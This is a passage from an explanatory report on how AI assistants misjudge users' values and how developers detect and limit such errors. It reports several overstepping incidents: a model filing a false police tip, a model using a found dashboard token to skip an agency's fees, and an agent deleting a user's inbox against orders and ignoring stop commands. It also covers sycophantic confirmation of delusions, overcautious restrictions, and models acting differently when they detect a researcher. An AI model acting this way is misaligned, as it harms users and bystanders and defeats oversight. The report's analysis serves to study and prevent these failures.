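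To protect privacy, language models, not people, read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three scales. On the beliefs scale, "severe" means that the assistant confirmed delusions or invented information. On the actions scale, it means that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of their life.

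The table combines rates from Anthropic's summary of the study with the paper's own figures for conversations that contained signs of actual distortion.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

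About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one scale, compared with under 1% of those on software.

The severe rates are rough. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a moderate case rated severe counts as agreement. Severe cases are also rare, so small errors matter a lot. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating for actions to one conversation in 10,000, those mistakes would account for 60% of the severe cases in that row.

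### Why potential is not harm

The ratings measure the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or what she did afterwards. The paper compares this potential to that in a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what she knows about her own health. The doctor could easily override her values, but whether that happens depends on what the doctor does.

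The scale for actions mostly measures how much a user delegates, not how well the assistant understands her. Someone who asks for the exact wording of every message to her landlord delegates a lot, but she may get just the messages she wanted. The calendar assistant could misjudge one dinner in a month of routine scheduling and probably still get a low rating. The rates of severe ratings therefore can't be used to estimate how often assistants misjudge people.

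The signs of actual distortion are more informative. Signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. That is about 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential on that scale. Typically, users had sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted or coached, then came back upset, with remarks like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

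This is evidence that assistants sometimes help people do things they don't endorse, but the cause is harder to identify. Claude may have misjudged how a user wanted to treat her partner. It may have helped her act on anger that had passed by morning, which is also a misreading of her values if she would have preferred to wait. Or it may have written exactly what she meant and misjudged how her partner would react, which is a mistake about the facts. People also regret honest messages that get a bad reply. The study can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show what she would have sent without help.

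Regret is an even less reliable sign of distorted beliefs. The researchers found people who ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements because of beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most of them still held those beliefs. Claude usually contributed by agreeing too readily, and the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. For example, a user might ask whether her partner is manipulating her, and Claude might say he is after hearing only her side. If he isn't, Claude has misjudged the partner, a bystander, and the user may lose a relationship she would have wanted to keep.

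In most of these conversations, users asked for what Claude gave them. Anthropic describes people "voluntarily ceding" their judgment and Claude going along with it. This is closer to the brother who fetches painkillers than to the assistant that turns down an invitation unasked. *Who's in Charge?* goes further and argues that people have to discover their own values, so an assistant that supplies its own judgments risks disempowering them even if it means well. One could reply that choosing to rely on an adviser can itself express a person's values. This is partly consistent with the paper, which says that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself.

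### What users thought of these conversations

The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

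The first student, who goes out before exams and suffers for it later, would probably approve of an assistant's help that evening and regret it when her results came out. This matters because developers train assistants partly on people's ratings. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

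Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says it can't tell whether this reflects a change in the models, in who uses them or in which conversations people rate. People who leave ratings may differ from other users, and they tend to rate conversations that stood out.

### The false murder tip

Incident reports describe single cases in more detail. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website for the Philadelphia police. Nobody had asked it to help solve a crime, though the tip could be mistaken for an overeager attempt to do so. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. The test was automated and involved no customer.

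Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the incident. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

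Anthropic says the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, the most likely cause is that the model mistook a working police form for practice material. The instructions also had a gap. The model was serving only the engineers who ran the test, and they did want it to complete tasks on webpages.

On present evidence, this isn't a case of harmful altruism. To call it a failure to consider bystanders, such as the victim's family and the detectives who might have followed up the tip, we would need to know whether the model understood that someone might read what it sent. Anthropic says its view of such cases may change with further analysis.

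Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several other incidents and describes their real-world impact as minimal. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. A state agency charged for its data, but the model found a token on the agency's public dashboard that let it search the database for free. The researcher presumably wanted the data, so the model was probably right about the goal but gave too little weight to the agency's conditions. If the researcher would have objected to getting the data that way, the model also misjudged what the researcher wanted, but the published account doesn't settle this.

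Fortune reports another incident in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. The model either lost an instruction or disregarded it.

### A deleted inbox

The clearest case of a lost instruction comes from Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta and described it on X in February 2026. She had given an agent access to her email through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a person's computer and accounts. She asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete and told it to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting messages anyway. She told it from her phone to stop, but it didn't, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

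Yue had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was far larger, and she attributed the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. She said the summary left out the instruction to wait.

The user had told the agent what she wanted, so it didn't have to infer it. After the compaction, though, it worked from a model of her values in which she mainly wanted a tidy inbox. In the models of deference, an assistant that loses information becomes less certain and so has more reason to ask. This agent had no sign that anything was missing, so it carried on as if it had permission.

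Afterwards the agent told her that it remembered the rule and had broken it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because she had already reminded it of the rule, and a language model asked to explain its behaviour can produce a plausible confession whether or not the confession is accurate. Telling whether the model had lost the instruction or disregarded it would require the text that was in its context when it started deleting.

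### Protecting people who may not need it

Some interventions come more from a company's rules than from the model's reading of a particular user. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI expected the reasoning model to respond better.

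In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive because of concerns about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. He was describing the restrictions in general, so his statement doesn't show how often the routing picked out the wrong people.

Such mistakes are probably hard to avoid because so few users are at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users, or 150 in every 100,000, have a conversation in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then for every 100,000 users it would flag 135 who are at risk and about 1,000 who aren't. About 88% of its flags would be wrong.

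A company could still be right to use this detector. If careful handling helps a person in danger more than about seven times as much as it harms someone who is merely venting, the policy does more good than harm. But the assistant still misreads each of the thousand others, and more accurate knowledge of the average user wouldn't prevent that. The error is partly a factual mistake about the user's state of mind and partly the result of a deliberate choice about which mistakes to accept.

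OpenAI began introducing age estimation in ChatGPT in January 2026 to give people under 18 a more restricted version. The system estimates a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed, what times of day it is active and what age the user has stated. When the signals are inconclusive, the system treats the user as a minor. An adult misclassified as a minor can restore full access by proving their age, for instance with a selfie.

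When an adult asks for a violent scene in a story and gets a softened one, the cause is a mistake about her age combined with a policy for cases of doubt. The assistant may understand what she wants. OpenAI acknowledges that such mistakes happen by offering a way to appeal, but the announcements didn't include a figure for how many adults are affected. Online complaints can't be used to work out that figure, because they don't show how many adults the system classified correctly or how many accepted the restrictions without complaining.

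It is also unclear whether these policies count as altruism in this report's sense. Protecting vulnerable users and avoiding lawsuits or bad publicity are both plausible motives, and an outsider can't determine the motive from the policy alone.

### One model, many users

A widely used assistant applies the same model of what people value to everyone who uses it, so a gap in that model can affect many people in the same way. When a friend misjudges someone's wishes, the mistake usually affects one person, and other people's friends make different mistakes.

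Suppose 1,000 exhausted people are each invited to a farewell dinner, and each has a different human helper with a 5% chance of wrongly declining the invitation. On average, 50 people miss their dinner, and the number will usually be between 36 and 64. If all 1,000 people instead use the same assistant, which has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes it decline every such invitation, the average is still 50, but either all of them miss their dinner or none do.

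In general, if n people each face a probability p of an error, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the variance of the number of errors is

n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation in this example is about 7. Raising ρ to 0.1 increases it to about 69. Even a weak correlation between errors therefore makes widespread failure much more likely, although it doesn't change the average.

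Real assistants fall somewhere between the two extremes. Each user sends different messages, and an assistant's answers vary by chance. *Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence that errors repeat, since its software found groups of conversations in which Claude had confirmed different users' persecution stories in similar emphatic words. But the software was designed to group similar conversations, so these groups don't show how strongly the errors correlate. The paper also calculates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs, if its rate matched Claude's.

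Shared errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. If someone likes to see friends when she is exhausted, an assistant may keep treating her as if she needs rest, and asking a second copy of the same model is unlikely to help. Someone with more typical habits may never notice the problem. An assistant can therefore have a low average error rate and still serve an identifiable minority poorly.

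One advantage of a shared error is that a developer who finds it can correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do for the mistakes of a thousand separate friends.

### What incident reports leave out

The error is often difficult to find. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks after the model sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The company also had every relevant transcript when it searched for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, but its first search missed an incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth, from January 2026, turned up in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

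That wider search first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. A misjudged preference leaves no comparable sign. In the calendar assistant's log, declining the farewell dinner would look like any other completed task, with a polite note sent to the right person.

Many people who suffer this kind of harm never report it. *Who's in Charge?* counted users who regretted a message only if they returned to the same conversation and said so, and it therefore describes its figures as a likely lower bound. If only one in ten did so, the true rate for actions would be about 1 in 560 conversations instead of 1 in 5,600, but the real proportion is unknown. The figure could also be too high if the classifier mistook ordinary disappointment for regret.

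Other users never find out that an assistant has harmed them. If the friend had left without mentioning the invitation again, the calendar user would not have known there was anything to complain about. Harm from excessive caution is especially easy to overlook, because someone who gets a bland answer rarely sees the better one she might have had. Reports therefore overrepresent visible, dramatic events such as deleted email relative to small losses, which may be far more common.

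Public incident reports also leave out successful interventions. Twenty complaints about declined invitations would be alarming if an assistant had declined fifty, but much less so if it had declined a million and people were glad to avoid the rest. Pei and colleagues could calculate an acceptance rate because they had collected both good and bad responses. Incident reports don't include the successes, so they can show that a particular failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not how often help goes wrong.

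## Ways to detect a wrong model of someone's values

A misjudged preference leaves no obvious trace in an assistant's log, so developers have to look for it. They can have the assistant predict a person's decisions and compare the predictions with what she decides. They can also inspect the assistant's assumptions about her, or ask her later whether the help was what she wanted.

### A trial period of obedience

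Milli and colleagues, who found that a robot with missing features could do worse than one that followed every order, also suggest a way to catch the problem early. It uses their result that a robot of a certain type follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. The robot must be one that picks the weights that make her orders most likely. The test has four steps:

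1. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations.
2. For each order, it estimates her weights from that order alone, as if it were the first she had given, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action.
3. It calculates the share of orders it would have reproduced.
4. If the share is well below one, it keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate of what she wants.

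In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with a complete list did as well as before.

Suppose a robot chooses among ten actions but tracks only how much sleep each one leaves her. Whatever weight it gives to sleep, it will favor either the action that leaves her the most sleep or the one that leaves her the least. It can therefore match only two of the ten orders she could give, so it will probably fail the test. But a robot that tracks nine or more unrelated features can nearly always find weights that make any one of the ten actions the best. It would pass even if she cared about none of those features. The test therefore catches feature lists that are much too short, but it can miss a long list that leaves out what she cares about.

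Robots that learn from physical corrections have a similar problem. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot has no feature for that distance, but the push also changes its distance to the table, so it learns to move closer to the table. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how well any goal it knows explains the push, and learn little when none fits. This reduced unintended learning in a user study. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out a limit of such methods. A robot that can represent many goals will usually find one that roughly explains a correction, and will treat the mismatch as noise. It may need many corrections before it can tell that no single goal explains them all.

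The trial-period test doesn't transfer directly to a language model, which has no explicit list of weights. No theorem guarantees that the model would reproduce a first order, so a low share could have causes other than a missing feature. A high share would also mean little, because a language model can generate a plausible motive for almost any instruction after seeing it.

A language model can still predict a user's choices before it sees them. For a few weeks, the calendar user could answer every invitation herself while the assistant privately recorded what it expected her to do. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) describes a test in which models write the user's next message, designed to show whether they anticipate what follows their answers. That test could serve as a similar check. Poor predictions would be a clear warning, but good ones would be less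 informative, because an assistant could predict every time the student who discounts the future goes out for the evening and still not know that she regrets it.

### Comparing confidence with approval

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often predictions come true. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure of approval in each of 200 cases, and users approve in 140. It should have expected 20 disapprovals, but there were 60. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2, so the excess of 40 is more than nine standard deviations, which chance can't plausibly explain.

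The assistant should have been about 70% sure. In the version of the calendar example where a wrong refusal loses 2 and a question loses 0.5, it should ask unless it is more than 75% sure. So it should have asked in all 200 cases, but it would have acted alone.

The calculation is less decisive if the errors are correlated, for example because most of the cases come from a few users. A correlation of 0.1 between errors would raise the standard deviation to about 19, so the excess would be only about two standard deviations. Developers therefore need cases from many different people.

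A good average can also hide serious errors. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 predictions and is 90% sure of each:

| Users | Predictions | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With typical habits | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| With unusual habits | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The assistant looks perfectly calibrated, although it is wrong about the second group more often than it is right. The same would happen if the first row were routine decisions and the second were major ones, such as whether to accept a job. Developers can find the problem by checking each group separately, but they have to know which groups to check. Major decisions are also rare. If a user faces five in a year, an assistant that is correctly 90% sure of each will still get at least two wrong about 8% of the time, so two disapprovals would be only weak evidence that its model of that user is wrong.

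An assistant that asks only when it is unsure creates another gap in the evidence, because it gets no answers about the cases where it was most confident. Overconfidence does the most damage in those cases, so the assistant could also ask about a small random sample of them.

### Recent evidence of overconfidence

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, measured calibration on real people's reactions. They gave their models between 3 and 72 of a person's earlier likes and dislikes of comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, and had them predict the next one. They compared the models with a baseline that used only the person's past share of likes.

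The last column of the table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into ten bands by confidence. For the assistant with 200 cases, this error would be 0.20.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past share of likes | 59.0% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 0.064 |
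| Ministral 3 3B | 49.1% | 66.3% | 64.8% | 0.165 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 0.200 |
| Ministral 3 8B, trained on the task | 75.8% | 78.3% | 66.2% | 0.006 |

The larger untrained model was more accurate than the smaller one but also more overconfident, and the baseline beat both. Training on the reactions of 3,247 other people almost eliminated the calibration error, which is encouraging for developers who have records of what people chose. But the models were small, and three quarters of the comments were in Luxembourgish. The calibration error of 0.006 is also an average, so the model could still serve a minority of people badly.

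Most other evidence on calibration concerns questions with a correct answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They tended to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. In one hard task, the models were given a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and had to guess the age at death to within a year. Their average confidence was 34%, but their chance of being right was under 10%. Predicting what a particular person wants is often hard too, so models seem likely to be overconfident there. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and those built for reasoning were much better calibrated on the lifespan questions.

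A model's stated confidence sometimes hardly varies with its accuracy. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the items that models recommended existed in the catalogue. Across twelve conditions, the share that did ranged from 39% to 99%, while average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%. Confidence depended mostly on which model was answering.

Models also rate an answer as more likely to be right when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models factual questions, each with a proposed answer in either the model's message or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Depending on how they asked, models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer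 presented as the user's. Presenting it as the user's made their confidence more accurate.

The experiment didn't cover preferences. If the effect extends to them, the calendar assistant would be too sure that its user wants rest, partly because it reached that conclusion itself. Developers could easily test this by presenting the conclusion to the model as someone else's suggestion and asking how likely it is to be true.

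### Profiles that users can read

Poor calibration is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the mistake. A profile written in plain language can. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes film recommenders that write such profiles and let users delete dislikes they don't have. Many chat assistants also let users read and delete stored memories. People may well find things to change, since users in earlier studies of advertising and social-media profiles were often surprised by what companies had inferred, according to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026).

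Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models make unsupported claims about a person. They gave 12 models three facts about a fictional person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. The share of claims without adequate support in the three facts ranged from 35% to 49% across models and from 27% to 59% across tasks. The tasks partly explain these rates, since nobody can describe an apartment from three unrelated facts without inventing something. An unsupported claim may also be true.

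Self-checks were a poor way to compare models. Qwen3-8B judged 13% of its own claims unsupported, while the independent judge found 49% unsupported. Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, although this pattern is uncertain with only 12 models. Self-checks were still moderately useful for identifying the weaker claims within a single model's output. In a small pilot over eight rounds of conversation, the five models that added inferences fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier ones. However, the pilot used only two fictional people, and the models were instructed to preserve what they had stored.

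The mistakes in profiles drawn from real conversations are more ordinary. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had annotators judge what a model had inferred about users from their chats. Of 1,225 doubtful inferences, 54% were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. Another 16% confused the user with the task, as when the model credited a user with five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter.

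The researchers then trained a small program to flag doubtful entries and had the original model revise them. In a test on 250 entries, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. The annotators weren't the users, so they could judge whether the conversation supported an entry but not whether it was true. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) applies a similar check to ChatGPT's memories, rating each on a scale from directly stated by the user to unsupported or contradicted.

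An accurate profile can still lead to bad decisions. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) lists several ways this happens. An assistant may act on a preference the user no longer holds, or build its answer on an assumption without saying so. It may also apply a real preference where it isn't relevant. In one example, a user asks whether DHL delivers to homes in Hoi An, and the answer dwells on convenience because the user usually cares more about it than price.

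The calendar user's profile might have said that she was exhausted and wanted quiet evenings. She would have agreed, without knowing that the assistant would put rest above a last chance to see her friend. A profile lists what she cares about but rarely shows how the assistant would weigh one thing against another. She would be more likely to notice the error if the assistant showed her a few decisions it would make for her, such as declining a farewell dinner.

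### Probes of a model's picture of its user

A language model may also make assumptions that never appear in its output. Researchers look for these with probes, simple programs trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to build a dashboard showing what a chatbot appeared to assume about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

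Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked those results and found that the wording of the conversations predicted the same traits with 92% to 98% accuracy, without any information from inside the chatbot. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with assigned traits, so the traits were easy to spot in the text. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the chatbot had a model of its users, though it may well have had one.

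In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this problem by trying to read what the model believes about the user rather than what is true of them. They ask a model multiple-choice questions about a user after a conversation and record its answers. They then compress the model's internal activity during the conversation into a short list of numbers and insert the numbers into a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. They train the compression until the copy gives the same answers.

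They also tested probes trained on artificial statements about users. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.99 on similar statements but only 0.43 on natural conversations with Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. Changing the inserted numbers also changed the model's behavior. For example, when the researchers switched a user's apparent income from middle to low, the model recommended cheaper travel. This is better evidence that the model uses the information, although changing one trait often altered others.

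The method covers a fixed list of 13 traits, such as income, political orientation and emotional state. None of them would show whether a tired user still wants to see a friend. The method also detects only the model's assumptions about the user, so someone still has to check whether they are true.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied what models think a user wants from a conversation. When they asked models to describe users seeking personal advice, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". In a separate study, people asking the same question expected objective information more often from an AI system than from another person. Models may therefore be reassuring people who wanted an honest assessment.

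The researchers also trained probes on these descriptions and used them to adjust the models' internal activity, which made the models flatter users less. So the assumptions seem to influence behaviour. However, the probe for the assumption that a user wants objectivity was unexpectedly linked to more flattery. A label such as "objectivity-seeking" may not describe what a probe measures.

Test results can also depend on who runs the test. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can report lower confidence about their own behaviour when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. A test run from a researcher's account may therefore misrepresent how a model treats other users.

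### Corrections, reversals and later endorsement

Users provide evidence once they see what an assistant has done. A correction such as "never turn down a farewell" identifies the mistake, while a reversal, such as accepting an invitation the assistant had declined, shows that the user disagreed but not why. Users tend to complain only when the harm is large enough to be worth the effort.

All three depend on users noticing the assistant's mistakes. Suppose an assistant declines 100 invitations and users would object to 30 of those decisions. If they notice half of the 30 and reverse a third of the ones they notice, the log will contain five reversals, and the assistant will appear to be wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%. Developers could get a better estimate by showing users a random sample of decisions and asking whether they object to each one.

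The timing of the question also matters. Both students described earlier would approve of an evening out before an exam, but only the one who discounts the future would regret it once the results came out. Later endorsement, meaning approval after seeing the consequences, can therefore distinguish two people whose choices look the same. Immediate ratings are less useful. *Who's in Charge?* found that users who had acted on false beliefs still rated those conversations favourably.

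Later endorsement has weaknesses too. Someone who made a sensible choice may regret it because of bad luck. Asking whether she would want the same decision again, knowing only what she knew then, may help. Giving her opinion after the exam more weight than her opinion on the evening itself is also a value judgment.

A wrong estimate is harder to detect when the help has changed what she wants. Suppose the calendar assistant declines most invitations for six months. Her friends stop inviting her, she gets used to quiet evenings, and she tells the developers that the assistant understands her perfectly. She might say this even if its original estimate was wrong, because her preferences have adapted to her quieter life.

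Developers could detect such a change by comparing people who use the assistant, as she does, with similar people who answer their own invitations. Suppose 60% of each group preferred quiet evenings at the start. If six months later the figure is 80% among those with the assistant and still 60% among those without it, the assistant has probably changed what some people want. That isn't necessarily bad, since someone who takes up running with an assistant's encouragement may be glad of it for good reasons. To judge the change, developers would need to know whether she understood what was happening and could easily have gone back to her old habits. Her statement from before the help began would be useful evidence, because the assistant couldn't yet have influenced it.

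Bystanders have even less opportunity to correct an assistant. The friend who received the polite refusal had no reason to think software wrote it. If she was hurt, she might have told the user, or said nothing and left the country. The assistant would take a reply such as "What a shame, take care of yourself" as a sign that the refusal had gone well. In the phone test where an assistant mistakenly blocked Bob's new number, the block also cut off the person most likely to object.

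Even a bystander who knows that an assistant was responsible usually has no account with it and no way to rate it. Developers collect ratings almost entirely from users, so an assistant that pleases its users but harms other people can score well. Developers could survey a sample of the people who receive an assistant's messages, but the survey would reveal that an assistant wrote them, which some users would rather keep private.

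## Ways to limit the damage from a wrong estimate

Even careful checks will miss some errors, especially when the people harmed never find out or cannot complain. Developers therefore also need safeguards that work before anyone notices that an assistant is wrong about what someone values. Some safeguards give the person a chance to object, and others restrict what a mistaken assistant can do.

### When a question is worth asking

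In the calendar example, asking a question carried a penalty of 0.5. With that penalty, an assistant should ask a reliable user if its chance of error is above 2.5% for a mistake that carries a penalty of 20 for her, or above 25% for one that carries a penalty of 2.

Real users sometimes answer wrongly. Suppose an action is bad with probability p and would then cost the user L, while a good action is worth G to her, and she answers wrongly with probability w in either case. A question then prevents a bad action with probability 1 − w but blocks a good one with probability w. If the question costs c, it pays when

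p(1 − w)L > c + (1 − p)wG

If G is 10 and one answer in ten is wrong, the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 8% when L is 20, and from 25% to about 54% when L is 2. The assistant still has good reason to ask when a mistake would be serious, but little reason when it would be minor. These thresholds apply to the true chance of error, so a poorly calibrated assistant will still ask at the wrong times.

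Frequent questions can also make the user's answers worse. Suppose an assistant faces 100 decisions in a week, each with a possible loss of 20. The chance of error is 30% in ten of them and 3% in the other 90. Each decision justifies a question on its own, and asking about all 100 saves the user 64 in total if she reads every question. If the volume leads her to approve half of them without reading, the saving falls to 7. Asking about only the ten riskiest decisions saves 55 if she gives those her full attention.

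In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that act unasked, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the assistant a budget for questions, so each question has to be worth more than the others it would displace. They also point out that a question provides no useful information if no answer could change what the assistant does next, although asking may still be polite.

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026, by Sturgeon, Chen, Nguyen-Hien and their colleagues, suggest that assistants ask too few questions. Language models wrote the requests or played the user in all three, so the results don't show how soon real people tire of questions or how carefully they answer the twentieth.

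Newer systems learn when to ask as well as what to ask. Tang and colleagues describe AQuA, which answers questions about images. Depending on how ambiguous a question is, it guesses, lists the possible answers or asks what the user meant. Finding out whether such systems leave people better off in everyday use requires tests with real users.

### Actions that users can undo

An undo button reduces the loss from a mistake only if the user notices the mistake in time. Suppose a wrong refusal causes a loss of 2 if she reverses it in time and 20 if she doesn't, while asking her first causes a loss of 0.5. If she has a 50% chance of noticing in time, the average loss from a wrong refusal is 11, and the assistant should ask whenever its chance of error is above about 4.5%. If she has a 90% chance, the average loss is 3.8 and the threshold is about 13%. An assistant that assumes every reversible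 action does little harm will therefore act without asking too often.

Developers can make users more likely to notice a wrong estimate. Suppose an assistant thinks a user wants to rest and decides to decline a friend's invitation for her. It could write the refusal, tell her about it and wait a day before sending it. The delay protects her even if the assistant is certain that she wants to rest, because it doesn't depend on the assistant's estimate. It also protects her friend, who might be hurt by a refusal even if the user accepted an hour later.

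### Permission as a fixed limit

An assistant that weighs everything by expected value will exceed its authority whenever the benefit looks large enough. Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a fixed limit that no benefit can outweigh. The assistant may take an action only if it passes two tests:

- The user has permitted it, according to a record of what the assistant may do, for what purpose and until when.
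- The probability that it causes a loss greater than H is at most ε, where H marks an unacceptable loss and ε is a small number.

Only verified consent can change the record. The assistant can't infer from a user's habits that she would probably agree, but it may ask her for permission, and it is always allowed to do nothing.

A permission test checks whether the user has allowed an action, so it doesn't depend on what the assistant believes about the user's values. If software outside the model enforces the test, the model can't override it even when its estimate is wrong. A record of permissions kept outside the conversation might have saved Summer Yue's inbox, because the rule against deleting messages would not have disappeared when the software summarised the conversation.

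The risk test, however, uses the assistant's own beliefs, so it is least reliable when the assistant is overconfident, which is when the user most needs it. Suppose H is 15 and ε is 5%. An assistant that correctly estimates a 30% chance of losing 20 must not decline the dinner, but an overconfident one that puts the chance at 1% may decline it.

Permission also doesn't prevent bad decisions within its limits. If the calendar user had told the assistant it could decline invitations, the refusal would have passed the first test. Narrower permissions, such as one covering only work meetings, would reduce this problem, but she would have to foresee which cases matter and spend more time setting the rules.

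### Keeping options open until the goal is clear

An assistant that expects to learn more about a person's goal later has a reason to avoid closing off options now. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) model this idea as an assistance game in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. The assistant starts with only a probability distribution over the goals the person might have, and it must choose how to act until she tells it the true goal at some random moment. From then on, it pursues that goal as well as possible.

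They prove that the best policy balances the reward it expects to earn before she speaks against how well it could still serve her afterwards. If she has the same chance q of speaking at each step, the assistant can find this policy by maximising the reward

R′(s) = (1 − q) · E[R(s)] + q · E[V*(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − q)γ. Here R(s) is the worth of being in situation s, and V*(s) is the most the assistant could achieve from s once it knew the goal. Both averages run over the goals she might have. The second term favours situations from which the assistant could still serve many different goals.

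The calendar case shows why waiting can help. Declining now is worth 1 on average. Suppose the assistant can wait until the day of the dinner, and she says what she wants before then with probability q. If she does, the assistant declines only if she wants to rest, which is worth 7 on average. If she doesn't, it can decline at the last moment, which is still worth 1 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 6q. If keeping her friend in suspense lowers that value by 0.5, waiting is better whenever q is above 1/12.

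The theorem guarantees the best average result, but only under strong assumptions. The person must eventually reveal her whole goal, the assistant's actions must not affect when she reveals it, and the assistant's initial probabilities must be right. If the assistant assigns zero probability to her wanting to say goodbye to a friend, it will have no reason to keep that option open.

A side-effect penalty reduces this dependence on knowing her goals. One version, attainable utility preservation, changes the assistant's reward to

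R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

The sum runs over n auxiliary goals, which the designer can choose at random. Q_i measures how well the assistant could achieve goal i after taking action a, or after doing nothing for a moment, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more an action changes what the assistant could still achieve, the larger its penalty. Turner and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which agents with random auxiliary goals made fewer irreversible changes while still pursuing their assigned goal. One test grid contains a crate that the agent can never retrieve after pushing it into a corner.

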